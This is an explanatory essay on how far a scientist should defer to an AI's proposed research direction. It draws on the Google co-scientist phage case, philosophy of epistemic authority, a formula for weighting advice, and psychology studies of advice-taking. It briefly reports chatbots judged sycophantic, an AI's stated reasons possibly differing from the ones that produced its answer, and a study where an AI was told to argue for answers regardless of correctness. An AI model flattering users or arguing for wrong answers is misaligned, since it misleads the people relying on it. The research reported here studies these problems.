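# When a Human Researcher Should Defer to an AI's Proposed Research Direction

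## What does it mean to defer to an AI about what to research?

AI systems now suggest what scientists should study as well as helping them study it. An AI may propose a research direction, meaning a problem, a general approach and some first steps, which would commit a researcher to weeks or more of work. She then has to decide how far to follow it. She defers if she adopts the AI's judgement, or acts on it, in place of her own because she thinks the AI is more reliable. People defer in this way to doctors, colleagues and reference books every day, usually with some idea of how often the source is right, but AI systems still have only a short record of proposing research directions.

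### A test case from microbiology

José Penadés and Tiago Costa, two microbiologists at Imperial College London, received one early proposal in a trial of Google's AI co-scientist. The co-scientist is a team of software agents running on Google's Gemini language model. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which some agents search the literature and write hypotheses, others criticise and revise them, and a tournament of simulated debates ranks the results. A high rank therefore reflects the system's own assessment of a hypothesis that no one has yet tested.

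Costa first asked the system how conjugation starts, which biologists had failed to explain for 70 years. Conjugation is the direct transfer of DNA from one bacterium to another. The system returned five hypotheses, but checking the top one would have taken many months, as Costa recalled in *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Penadés proposed instead giving the system a problem that the two laboratories had just solved, so they could check its answer at once. They had kept their own answer secret while they sought a patent.

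The problem concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail determines which species the phage can enter. Phage satellites are stretches of bacterial DNA that spread by exploiting phages. One family of them, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own heads but no tails. Yet He, Patkowski and colleagues found nearly identical copies of one cf-PICI in seven species across five genera (*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, 2025). Their explanation was that cf-PICIs leave the cell as tailless heads when it bursts, then pick up loose tails outside it, including tails from phages that infect other species. The resulting particle can inject its DNA into whatever species the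 tail fits.

According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received the research question, the scientists' introduction and their list of references, but none of the unpublished results. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs widen their host range by interacting with the tails of many different phages. The system also pointed to the adapter and the connector, two proteins at the joint between head and tail that the laboratories already knew were decisive. It did not explain where or how a head joins a foreign tail. Penadés pressed it on this in a second round, and said on the podcast that the reply was "crap".

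Published work had come very close to the answer. Two years earlier, Penadés and other colleagues had described the family in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023). They showed that the tail is the only part of a phage's structure these elements need. They also noticed that the elements turn up in distantly related bacteria, and suggested either an exceptionally broad host range or a very old origin. Biologists had known for half a century that heads from one mutant phage and tails from another will join in a test tube. The Imperial group didn't put these facts together because they shared the field's assumption that whatever leaves an infected cell already has both its head and its tail. Penadés acknowledged this: "it was there. We all knew that".

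The co-scientist made a short inference that specialists had missed for years, which is a real but limited achievement. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the Google study was "more of a showcase paper". The people who wrote the introduction and picked the references already knew the answer, and their selection may have biased the material towards it. But Penadés recalled giving the same input to other AI systems, and none came close. Either way, one success on one question isn't enough to estimate how often the system succeeds.

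Nobody deferred to the AI in this test, because the scientists already had the answer. If Penadés had been able to ask the same question several years earlier, he would have received a hypothesis that contradicted what everyone in his field assumed. It would have come with no mechanism, and he would have received a poor reply when he asked for one. A sensible expert might well have dropped the hypothesis, and the laboratory would have spent years on work that it could have avoided.

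### What an AI proposes and what a researcher can do about it

Proposals differ in how much a researcher gives up by following them. The smallest proposals concern the next experiment. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes Robin, a system that reads data as well as papers. After a first round of laboratory work on a degenerative eye disease, Robin recommended measuring which genes were active in cells treated with one compound. If such a suggestion is bad, the laboratory loses some days and reagents.

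In a proposal about the approach, the problem is already settled and the AI suggests a way to attack it. Earlier in the same project, Robin had suggested treating the disease by getting cells at the back of the eye to clear away more debris. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes another example. Dewpoint Therapeutics had been looking for ways to dissolve condensates, which are droplets of molecules inside cells. The co-scientist suggested the reverse, gluing the droplets together so that the trapped proteins might stop the cell from reading the cancer gene MYC. The researchers had never considered this and found it attractive in concept. Following such a proposal can change what a team does for months.

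The largest proposals concern which problem to study. In every case so far, people had chosen the problem. Penadés and Costa asked about satellites, and Robin's users asked about the eye. The economist Ajay Agrawal, whom 张 quotes, regards asking the question as the most valuable part of research now. If an AI advised Penadés to leave satellites altogether, he would need a much better reason to follow the advice, because he would have to give up equipment, students' projects and two decades of expertise.

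Whatever the size of the proposal, a researcher can respond to it in roughly four ways:

1. She can ignore it, so that neither her plans nor her opinions change.
2. She can count it as evidence. The decision stays with her, but the AI's preference shifts her opinion somewhat, as a colleague's would.
3. She can adopt it for a trial, with a limit on time or money and a point at which she will stop and look.
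4. She can adopt it outright and commit the whole of the available time.

Penadés chose to test one of the co-scientist's other ideas, that satellites might also travel by conjugation. He had always assumed that phage satellites move by phage. His laboratory has begun experiments, in his words, "to see if that's true or not".

A researcher can defer to an AI in belief, by adopting its opinion, or in action, by doing what it recommends. She can do what it recommends while doubting it. Two weeks on an unlikely idea may be worthwhile if she can spare the time and success would matter a great deal. She may also accept that the AI's direction is more promising but still work on her own because that is the one her grant pays for. Deference in belief probably needs closer monitoring, because an adopted opinion, unlike a trial, has no end date. After some months, she may forget that the opinion came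 from the AI and count it as independent support for the AI's view.

People also defer for reasons that have little to do with reliability. A student may follow a supervisor's plan because the supervisor runs the laboratory. An AI has no such authority unless an employer grants it, so the reason to follow one has to be that it is right often enough.

### Right and wrong advice

If advice is either right or wrong, and a researcher either follows or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

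| | Researcher follows the advice | Researcher rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. When the choice is between two research directions, the advice is right if the recommended direction would have been a better use of time than the alternative. The imagined Penadés who drops the tail hypothesis under-relies, while a laboratory that had spent a year on a mistaken hypothesis because an AI proposed it confidently would have over-relied.

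Calibrated deference means following advice to the degree that its reliability on that kind of question warrants. It describes a habit over many decisions, and a well-calibrated researcher will still sometimes follow bad advice or reject good advice. Suppose an AI picks the better of two directions in 70 cases out of 100, and the researcher cannot tell its good picks from its bad ones. If she always follows it, she ends up with the better direction 70 times and over-relies 30 times. If she follows it only 70% of the time, choosing the occasions at random, she can expect the better direction in only 58 cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). She gains by rejecting advice only if she can tell, at least roughly, which picks are bad, or if her own picks are better than the AI's. A rate of 70% on one kind of question also doesn't carry over to another, since an AI that chooses experiments well may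 choose problems badly.

### Why a direction is harder to judge than a proof or a diagnosis

All of this assumes that somebody eventually learns which advice was right. How easily they can learn this depends on the task. On a crisp task, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, people can clearly check whether the work succeeded. Competent judges may disagree about whether a fuzzy task succeeded, even after examining the finished work.

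A mathematician who receives a proof from an AI has little need to defer, because she or a proof-checking program can go through it line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. A doctor often cannot verify an AI's diagnosis on the spot, but a biopsy or the course of the illness usually shows whether it was right. Similar patients also arrive every week, so a hospital can count how often the AI's diagnoses were correct.

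Choosing a research direction is a loosely defined task, and it can take a long time to learn whether the choice was right. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, note that an AI's hypothesis "can take decades to validate", which is why they tested the system on a question they had already answered. Faster tests can mislead, since advice that looks right after a month in the laboratory may look wrong after a clinical trial. In the 2026 study of the co-scientist, the cancer drug binimetinib, one of the system's suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, suppressed most of the leukaemia cell lines at very low concentrations. An earlier clinical trial had found that the drug alone did little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment. The system had instead proposed it for patients at the start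 of treatment, and cell lines cannot show whether it would help them.

Researchers also don't find out how the directions they passed over would have turned out, and this is a worse difficulty because waiting does not solve it. For the same leukaemia project, Gottweis and colleagues gave oncologists the system's thirty top-ranked drug candidates. The team tested five in the laboratory, and three worked against the cells. Those experiments fill in the left-hand column of the table, but the right-hand column stays empty because they could not show how many of the other 25 would have worked. Drug candidates are at least cheap enough to test in batches. Someone choosing how to spend a year tests one direction, so she gets evidence only about the advice she followed.

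A research direction can be good because its central idea is true, because it would matter if true, because a particular laboratory can carry it out, or because nobody has tried it. The co-scientist's standard instructions call for hypotheses that are plausible, novel, testable and safe. Experts who assessed its output on 11 research goals gave it average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. A direction can easily have one of these qualities without another. The tail hypothesis was true and important, though after the 2023 paper its novelty is open to argument. The conjugation idea was new to the laboratory, but nobody yet knows whether it is true. A researcher and an AI may agree on every fact about two directions and still rank them differently because one of them gives novelty more weight. It then makes no sense to ask which of the two is more reliable until they have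 settled what they are judging.

### Directions A and B

An invented case combines these difficulties. A researcher has three months free before her next commitment, enough time to pursue only one direction properly. She prefers direction B, which extends a method she has used before and on which she has some encouraging early results. Her AI system, which has read far more of the literature than she has, proposes direction A, drawn from a neighbouring field that she knows only slightly. The system gives reasons and cites real papers. She finds the argument plausible and sees no flaw in it, but she cannot fully check it.

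She might dismiss the suggestion and get on with B. She might stay with B a little less confidently and read two of the cited papers, or give A the first two weeks and then decide, or spend all three months on it. If she commits to A and it comes to nothing, she will not find out whether B would have done the same, and if she gets a respectable paper out of B, she will have no reason to feel that anything went wrong, even if A would have been far better. She will therefore learn only slowly from her own experience whether to trust the AI next time. Her decision depends on how often she and the AI each choose well between directions like these, and she has no good count for either.

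## How much weight would an ideal reasoner give the AI's proposal?

Even a researcher who knew how often she and her AI each choose well would need a rule for combining their opinions. Philosophers looking for such a rule have mostly considered doctors, weather forecasters and churches. They disagree about whether a better judge's opinion should replace a person's own reasons or be one reason among them. A simple statistical formula for combining two uncertain estimates settles much of the dispute by showing when each side is right.

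### Should the AI's judgement replace the researcher's?

An epistemic authority is someone better placed than a given person to find the truth on some subject. According to Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, the fact that an authority believes a claim, p, "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", which is called preemption. A patient who takes a diagnosis preemptively sets aside her own guess about what is wrong instead of averaging it with the diagnosis. She may do this if she has judged conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the doctor than by working it out for herself. The authority need not be a person, and Zagzebski gives GPS systems as an example.

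The main argument for preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who used the example of selling shares. If an adviser is better than you at deciding when to sell, you will do worse by sometimes overruling the adviser than by always following the advice. The same reasoning applies to research directions. Suppose that the AI picks the better of two directions 70% of the time and the researcher 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 46 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 28 of those. If the researcher knows only which direction each of them prefers, she does best to follow the AI in every disagreement, even though her own judgment is better than chance.

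It should still change how confident she is. When she and the AI agree, they are right in 42 of 54 cases, or 78%, compared with 70% for the AI alone. A researcher who had thrown out her own reasons would miss this. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2016) likewise argues that preemption causes particular trouble when the person and the authority already share a belief. Raz's argument also doesn't account for how strongly each party holds its view. If she has excellent evidence for B and the AI finds A very slightly better, she may be right to choose B, and a tally of right and wrong picks would not show why.

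Zagzebski also replies to the philosopher Arnon Keren, who points out that an investor must either sell or not sell, whereas someone forming a belief can suspend judgement. Keren thinks suspending judgement is sometimes better than adopting the expert's view, because it is worse than believing a truth but better than believing a falsehood. Zagzebski answers that the expert can also recommend suspending judgement, and that one should then follow that advice. The researcher can stay undecided about A and B, but her three months will pass either way, so she has to choose what to do with them, just as the investor has to choose whether to sell.

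Baril, in a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, describes a further condition called content-independence, which means that the reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, there would have been a reason to believe the opposite. Few researchers would trust an AI in this way. If it proposed three months' work on a perpetual-motion machine, a researcher would lower her opinion of the AI and keep her beliefs about physics. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, makes the same point about a weather forecaster who is confident that it will rain eggplants tomorrow.

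Zagzebski does accept that authority comes in degrees, and that the degrees matter when someone is unsure whether an adviser is better enough to follow consistently. A driver has tested her GPS on hundreds of journeys, but the researcher has no comparable experience of her AI's choices of direction.

### Should it be one reason among others?

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) rejects "AI Preemptionism", which applies preemption to AI systems. Lange acknowledges the view's appeal, since AI systems outperform specialists in some narrow domains and don't get tired. But he argues that several familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI.

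Lange worries that an authority may lack reasons that its follower has. Users who know an AI's good record may assume that it has taken their reasons into account, but the researcher's AI cannot have considered her early results on B unless she supplied them. Lange also worries that people who have learned to trust a bad authority find it hard to notice that it is bad, and that an AI shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. The point about hesitation fits an image classifier better than a language model, which can express doubt and will write out reasons on request. But those reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, so they are a weaker safeguard than they seem.

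His remaining objection, which matters most for a long project, is that someone who gives up her own reasons and receives only a verdict has less to reason with. The essay *Dangers of deference* (2022) explains why this is a practical problem. A borrowed opinion lacks the detail that produced it, so it guides action poorly and the borrower cannot update it properly when evidence arrives. Suppose the researcher adopts A and gets a disappointing result in the third week. If she understands why A looked promising, she can tell whether the result rules A out or is a minor setback, but if she only knows that the AI preferred A, she has to go back and ask. One reader of the essay suggested that explorers should defer mainly about what is worth investigating and keep their own judgement about what is true. That would let her take up A without believing in it, though she would still have to learn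 the reasons for it as she went.

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is one reason for the user to weigh with her own. By default she defers to a system with a proven advantage. She withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- The evidence suggests bias or recurring errors.
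- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Most proposals of a research direction will fall into at least one of these. AI systems have too short a record of choosing research problems for anyone to have validated them the way hospitals validate a scanner. Scientists disagree about what is promising, so a respectable dissenter is usually easy to find. In the invented case, the researcher also has unpublished results. Under Lange's rule, she would therefore not fully defer. But she could still give the AI's opinion anywhere from almost no weight to a great deal, and Lange does not specify how much.

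The total-evidence view may also be too demanding for the researcher. To weigh the AI's judgement properly, she would have to track its errors, know where others had tested it, and work out which of her reasons it had missed. If she could do all this in a field she barely knows, she would have little need of the advice. Lange concedes that the account is demanding and that few current systems would qualify for deference under it. The closest are narrow systems, such as medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests and let doctors question odd results. A defender of preemption could add that a researcher who weighs the AI's judgement badly does worse than one who simply defers to it. In the earlier example, a researcher who sided with herself in a random half of the disagreements would choose the better direction 65 times in 100, compared with 70 if she always deferred.

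This is a fair objection to the total-evidence view as instructions for busy people, but it does little to support preemption. The researcher still has to establish that the AI is the better judge before she lets its judgment replace her own, and that is the hardest item on the list.

### Does the AI know more, or judge better?

Elga notes that someone who relies completely on a weather forecaster assumes that she has all the information he has and more, and that she draws the right conclusions from it. An AI may be ahead in only one of these respects, information or judgment. The AI has read far more papers than the researcher has, but she has seen her own results and knows what her equipment can do. Whether it would judge better from the same material is a separate question. In the phage satellite work, the co-scientist contributed by combining facts that the specialists already had.

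Elga gives each kind of deference a formula. You treat an adviser as an *expert* if you would adopt her probabilities as they stand:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)

Here H is any claim on the subject, P is your probability for it and P′ is the adviser's. You treat her as a *guru* if you trust her judgement completely but have extra information, X, that she lacks:

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

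If the forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, not her 5%. Both formulas resemble the Principal Principle (discussed in Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, 2004), which links a rational person's confidence to objective chance. For example, someone who knows only that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads should be 60% confident that it will.

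The researcher can give the AI her unpublished results and ask again, as Lange also suggests, whereas she would often have to guess how those results would change a human adviser's view. If the AI switches to B, the missing results explain the disagreement. If it still recommends A, either it has information she lacks, in which case she can read the papers it cites, or it weighs the same facts differently. The test depends on the AI responding to the results themselves and not to her evident preference for B.

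Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable, partly because nobody can be certain of their ability to pick good advisers. For the ordinary case, he proposes that when an adviser disagrees with you, you should set aside your reasoning on the disputed point and estimate how likely you would have been to be right in a disagreement of this sort. That estimate should be your new confidence in your view. Under this rule, you should give equal weight to a friend who judges horse races as well as you do, and more weight to a better judge.

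He argues that any other rule would let people manufacture evidence of their own skill. If you were 70% confident that you were right whenever you and your friend disagreed about which horse had won, then after many races you would conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes, without having looked up any of the results. Similarly, a researcher who has rejected 20 of her AI's proposals, each time 70% sure that she was right, may feel that she has seen it fail about 14 times, even though she has not observed a single failure. A researcher who always sides with the AI can overrate it in the same way.

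The circumstances of a disagreement can break the tie. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first may reasonably trust her own figure, because an absurd answer suggests a mistake. The researcher finds A plausible, so she cannot dismiss it as absurd.

Elga's rule is easiest to apply when you can assess the adviser without relying on the disputed question, as with a multiplication problem. It is much harder to apply to a moral question such as abortion. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the care of dying infants, so she never regarded Beth as an equally good judge of abortion. Research directions lie between these cases. The researcher can test the AI on settled facts about her own field, but much of the choice between A and B depends on wider opinions, such as which methods have little left to offer and which results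 matter. If she rates the AI lower for disagreeing with her about those, she has no outcomes to support that judgment, and she is again close to counting disagreements as the AI's mistakes.

### What can she check for herself?

Elga does not say how to tell how good an adviser is. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) addresses this question for a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. The researcher is an expert on B but close to a novice on A, so she needs some of this evidence.

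Arguments are of limited help to a novice, because she often cannot check the premises or tell how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that she can still watch how two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He adds that quick, smooth replies are a doubtful sign of expertise, because a skilled debater can give them without knowing more. They are even weaker evidence when they come from a language model, which will reply quickly and fluently to almost any objection. If the researcher asked her AI to defend B and it did so just as well, she would learn that its eloquent defense of A was little evidence that A was better.

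Agreement between advisers is useful only to the extent that they would make different mistakes. Suppose a researcher is undecided between directions A and B, and an AI is twice as likely to recommend A when A is the better direction as when B is. Its recommendation of A should raise her probability for A from 50% to 67%. If a second system of equal reliability, with independent errors, also recommends A, her probability should rise to 80%. If the second system merely repeats the AI's conclusions, it should stay at 67%. Goldman proves that even an adviser who agrees with a colleague only some of the time adds nothing if he is as likely to agree when the colleague is wrong as when the colleague is right. Language models that learned from much of the same text could easily share errors, so recommendations of A from three of them may be little more evidence than a recommendation from one.

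On Goldman's account, credentials are evidence of expertise because qualified people have examined the expert and found that she knows the field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A high score on questions with known answers is good evidence that an AI can do tasks with clear right answers, but much weaker evidence that it can choose good research problems. The co-scientist's ranking of its own hypotheses is not a credential, because the system is judging its own work.

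As for interests, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. An AI has no career to protect, though the company that sells it would like people to rely on it. The researcher has an interest in B, because she has a head start there, and an outsider deciding whether to believe her or the AI would have to count that against her.

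Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get, and he explains how she can use them without being an expert. Ordinary people cannot predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. A car owner can likewise see whether a mechanic's repair worked. No one ever gets to see in this way whether A was a better choice than B. The researcher can still check smaller predictions, such as whether an experiment the AI suggested gave the result it expected. She can learn from this something about the AI's grasp of the subject, but less about whether the subject was worth three months.

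### A formula for the weight

Suppose that the researcher has gathered all this evidence and formed some idea of how large her own errors and the AI's usually are. Each of them puts a number on how much better A is than B, in points on a scale they have agreed. Call the true difference d, her estimate h and the AI's estimate a. Each estimate is the truth plus an error:

h = d + eh  and  a = d + ea

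Assume for now that both estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average zero over many cases. The typical size (standard deviation) of the errors is σh for the human and σa for the AI. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises towards 1 as the human and the AI make more of the same mistakes.

The researcher moves some fraction w of the way from her estimate to the AI's. This is her weight on advice, which is 0 if she ignores the AI and 1 if she adopts its estimate. Her combined estimate is (1 − w)h + wa, and since the weights add up to 1, its error is (1 − w)eh + wea. The average squared error is therefore:

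V = (1 − w)²σh² + w²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσhσa

To find the lowest point of this curve, set its slope with respect to w to zero:

−2(1 − w)σh² + 2wσa² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσhσa = 0

Collecting the terms in w gives the best weight:

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa)

In the invented case, the researcher rates A as 2 points worse than B, and her typical error is 2. The AI rates A as 3 points better, and its typical error is 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, the AI's rating gets weight w = 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64. The combined estimate is 0.36 × (−2) + 0.64 × 3 = +1.2, so she should choose A. Its typical error is 1.2, smaller than hers or the AI's.

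| Assumption about the errors | Weight on the AI | Combined estimate for A | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 0.64 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 0.77 | +1.8 | 1.4 |
| Hers are the AI's plus noise (ρ = 0.75) | 1 | +3 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated, but the AI may have an unknown slant | 0.26 | −0.7 | 1.7 |

The AI's weight rises with the correlation because the researcher's less accurate estimate adds less and less information beyond what the AI's already contains. Setting w = 1 in the formula and simplifying gives ρ = σa/σh, which here is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. At that point her error equals the AI's error plus unrelated noise, so her estimate adds nothing and she should defer completely.

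Preemption is correct in this case. Elga's *expert*, who has all of your information and more, and uses it well, fits this case too. So does an AI whose user has read only some of the same papers, less carefully, and knows nothing else relevant. If ρ is lower than σa/σh, the researcher's estimate contains something that the AI's lacks, and the total-evidence view is correct. Giving the AI her unpublished results can therefore bring her closer to the point where she should defer, because fewer of her reasons are then hers alone. Lackey (2016) concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. The formula supports this, since the right policy depends on the errors.

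If the two judges have equal typical errors, w is one half at any correlation below 1. This resembles Elga's equal treatment of peers, although his rule concerns the probability of being right, and he warns against reading it as a general instruction to average. If the AI is the less accurate judge and its error is the researcher's plus noise, w falls to 0, which means ignoring the AI. This could happen if the AI mostly repeated back what she had told it.

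### What she would have to know

In the last row of the table, the estimates are the same but B wins. Here the AI may have a systematic error that affects all its judgements of this kind. It might overrate or underrate ideas from neighbouring fields, for instance. The researcher doesn't know the direction of this error, so her best guess is zero, but she thinks it could easily be 3 points either way. If she treats 3 as its standard deviation, the AI's total error variance is 1.5² + 3² = 11.25, and its typical error rises to about 3.4. The AI's weight drops to 4 / (4 + 11.25) = 0.26, and the combined estimate is −0.7.

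Asking the AI the same question a hundred times and averaging the answers can shrink the random error of 1.5, but not the slant, which is in every answer. Even with no random error, the weight would be only 0.31 and B would still be the better choice. If she overlooked the slant and used 0.64, her typical error would be about 2.3, which is worse than the 2 she would have if she ignored the AI.

With these two ratings, A scores higher than B whenever the weight on the AI exceeds 0.4. The weight equals 0.4 when the slant has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the decision depends on whether she thinks the likely slant is nearer to 1 point or to 3. Even in the case where B scores higher, the margin is small compared with the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve, A still has about a one-in-three chance of being the better direction, so a short pilot study could be more useful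 than further argument about the weight.

A bias of known size is easier to handle because the researcher can subtract it. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes how a decision-maker must allow for an expert who overstates or understates probabilities. It also reports a strict standard proposed by the statistician Dennis Lindley, under which an expert is calibrated for a decision-maker if the decision-maker would adopt the expert's probability as her own. In the case with unrelated errors and no slant, if the researcher knew that the AI overrated its own proposals by 2 points on average, she would correct its +3 to +1, and the two directions would come out almost level. If the AI picked A from many candidates, it has probably overrated A somewhat, because the highest-scoring option tends to have a score that is too high (the optimiser's curse).

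The formula also assumes she had no strong opinion before seeing the two estimates. Suppose she had good reason to expect projects in unfamiliar fields to be about 2 points worse than projects in her own, with a typical error of 1.5. Combining that expectation with the +1.2 would bring the estimate down to roughly zero. She should make this adjustment only if she hadn't already factored that expectation into her own rating of A, or she would be counting it twice.

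The researcher could measure the errors in her estimates and the AI's, and the correlation between those errors, only by carrying out both research directions each time and comparing the estimates with the results. Ten such comparisons would still leave the correlation uncertain by about ±0.3. If each direction took three months, the ten comparisons would take her five years, and by then she would probably be using a different AI.

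## Do people follow machine advice too little or too much?

A researcher who cannot measure her own errors or the AI's will probably weigh its proposal by habit, as people weigh most advice. Psychologists have studied these habits, and their results seem to conflict. In experiments on advice-taking, people usually move less towards an adviser's opinion than they should, but in experiments on automation, they accept machine errors that they could have caught. Differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict, although no participant had to choose a research direction.

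### How far people move towards advice

Most experiments on advice-taking follow a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, first estimates some quantity alone, such as the year of a historical event. She then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one, often with a reward for accuracy. These three numbers give her weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

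Suppose she guesses that the US Constitution was signed in 1750, the adviser says 1790, and she settles on 1760. She has moved 10 of the 40 years between her guess and the advice, so her weight on the advice is 0.25. The true date is 1787, so she should have moved much further. If the adviser had also said 1750, the formula would give no answer, and nobody could tell whether the advice had affected her.

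In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people answering questions about historical dates gave their own opinions more weight than their advisers', which made their answers less accurate. Other researchers have found the same tendency in many other tasks. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023), Bailey, Leon and colleagues combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39.

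When a judge and an adviser are equally accurate, the best weight to give the advice is one half, and 0.39 is not far below that. If their errors are unrelated and every judge uses a weight of 0.39, the typical error of the final estimate is only about 2% larger than with an even average. But Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that people often keep their own estimate or adopt the adviser's outright instead of combining them. If 61 people in 100 ignore the advice and 39 adopt it completely, the average weight is still 0.39, but the typical error is 41% larger than with an even average.

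Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but usually see only the adviser's conclusion. Other psychologists think that the first estimate acts as an anchor, or that people overrate their own ability. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, note that the discount also varies with the person's knowledge and uncertainty, the adviser's apparent expertise and the stakes. When Bailey and colleagues compared the possible influences, only signs of the advice's quality independently affected how much weight people gave it. If people discount advice mainly because they can't see the adviser's reasons, they should resist a language model much less, since it will supply as many reasons as they ask for.

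### Aversion to algorithms, and appreciation of them

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the phrase "algorithm aversion" with five experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). One task was to use application data to predict how well business students would do. Each participant first watched a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither, and then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. Participants who had watched the model, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human. *Human aversion?* (2025) summarizes the finding as people punishing algorithms for errors that they forgive in other people.

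Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same numerical advice. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Those who were told it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the others. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

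The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants never learned whether the algorithm had been wrong, while Dietvorst's had seen it make mistakes. A weight of 0.45 is also below one half, so people can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still use it too little. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) suggests that the stakes explain the difference, since choosing students has serious consequences and predicting which songs will be popular, another of Logg's tasks, does not. That may be part of it, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the stakes.

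Two large meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that both effects depend on circumstances. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined two decades of experiments on 76,142 consumers and found a slight average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) draws on more than 160 studies. Jackson Lu, one of its authors, told MIT that people favour AI only when they believe it is more capable than a human and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual, as in forecasting a product's sales.

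Much of this research measured which adviser people prefer, which is different from whether they follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking with a chatbot, another person or no one. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations were similar in all three groups.

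When AI advice is a bare number or a short verdict, people still discount it much as they discount advice from humans. In an online forecasting game with 69 players, Liu and Sinchaisri found that players gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert, a gap too small to be meaningful in a group that size. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. On average they moved only 7 percentage points towards the AI.

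Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm opinion, and less when they had been unsure. The rules of probability imply the opposite. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, and it classifies someone as over 21. A participant who thought that 50% likely should move to 80%, a shift of 30 points, but one who thought it 5% likely should rise only to about 17%, because she already has strong grounds for thinking the person is younger. People seem to react to the surprise of a contradiction as well as to its value as evidence. However, few participants probably knew exactly how reliable the AI was, and half received no information about its accuracy.

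### When the adviser can argue

A language model can argue for its answer as well as state it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much those arguments add. They chose 30 questions that people often get wrong, on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered all 30, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

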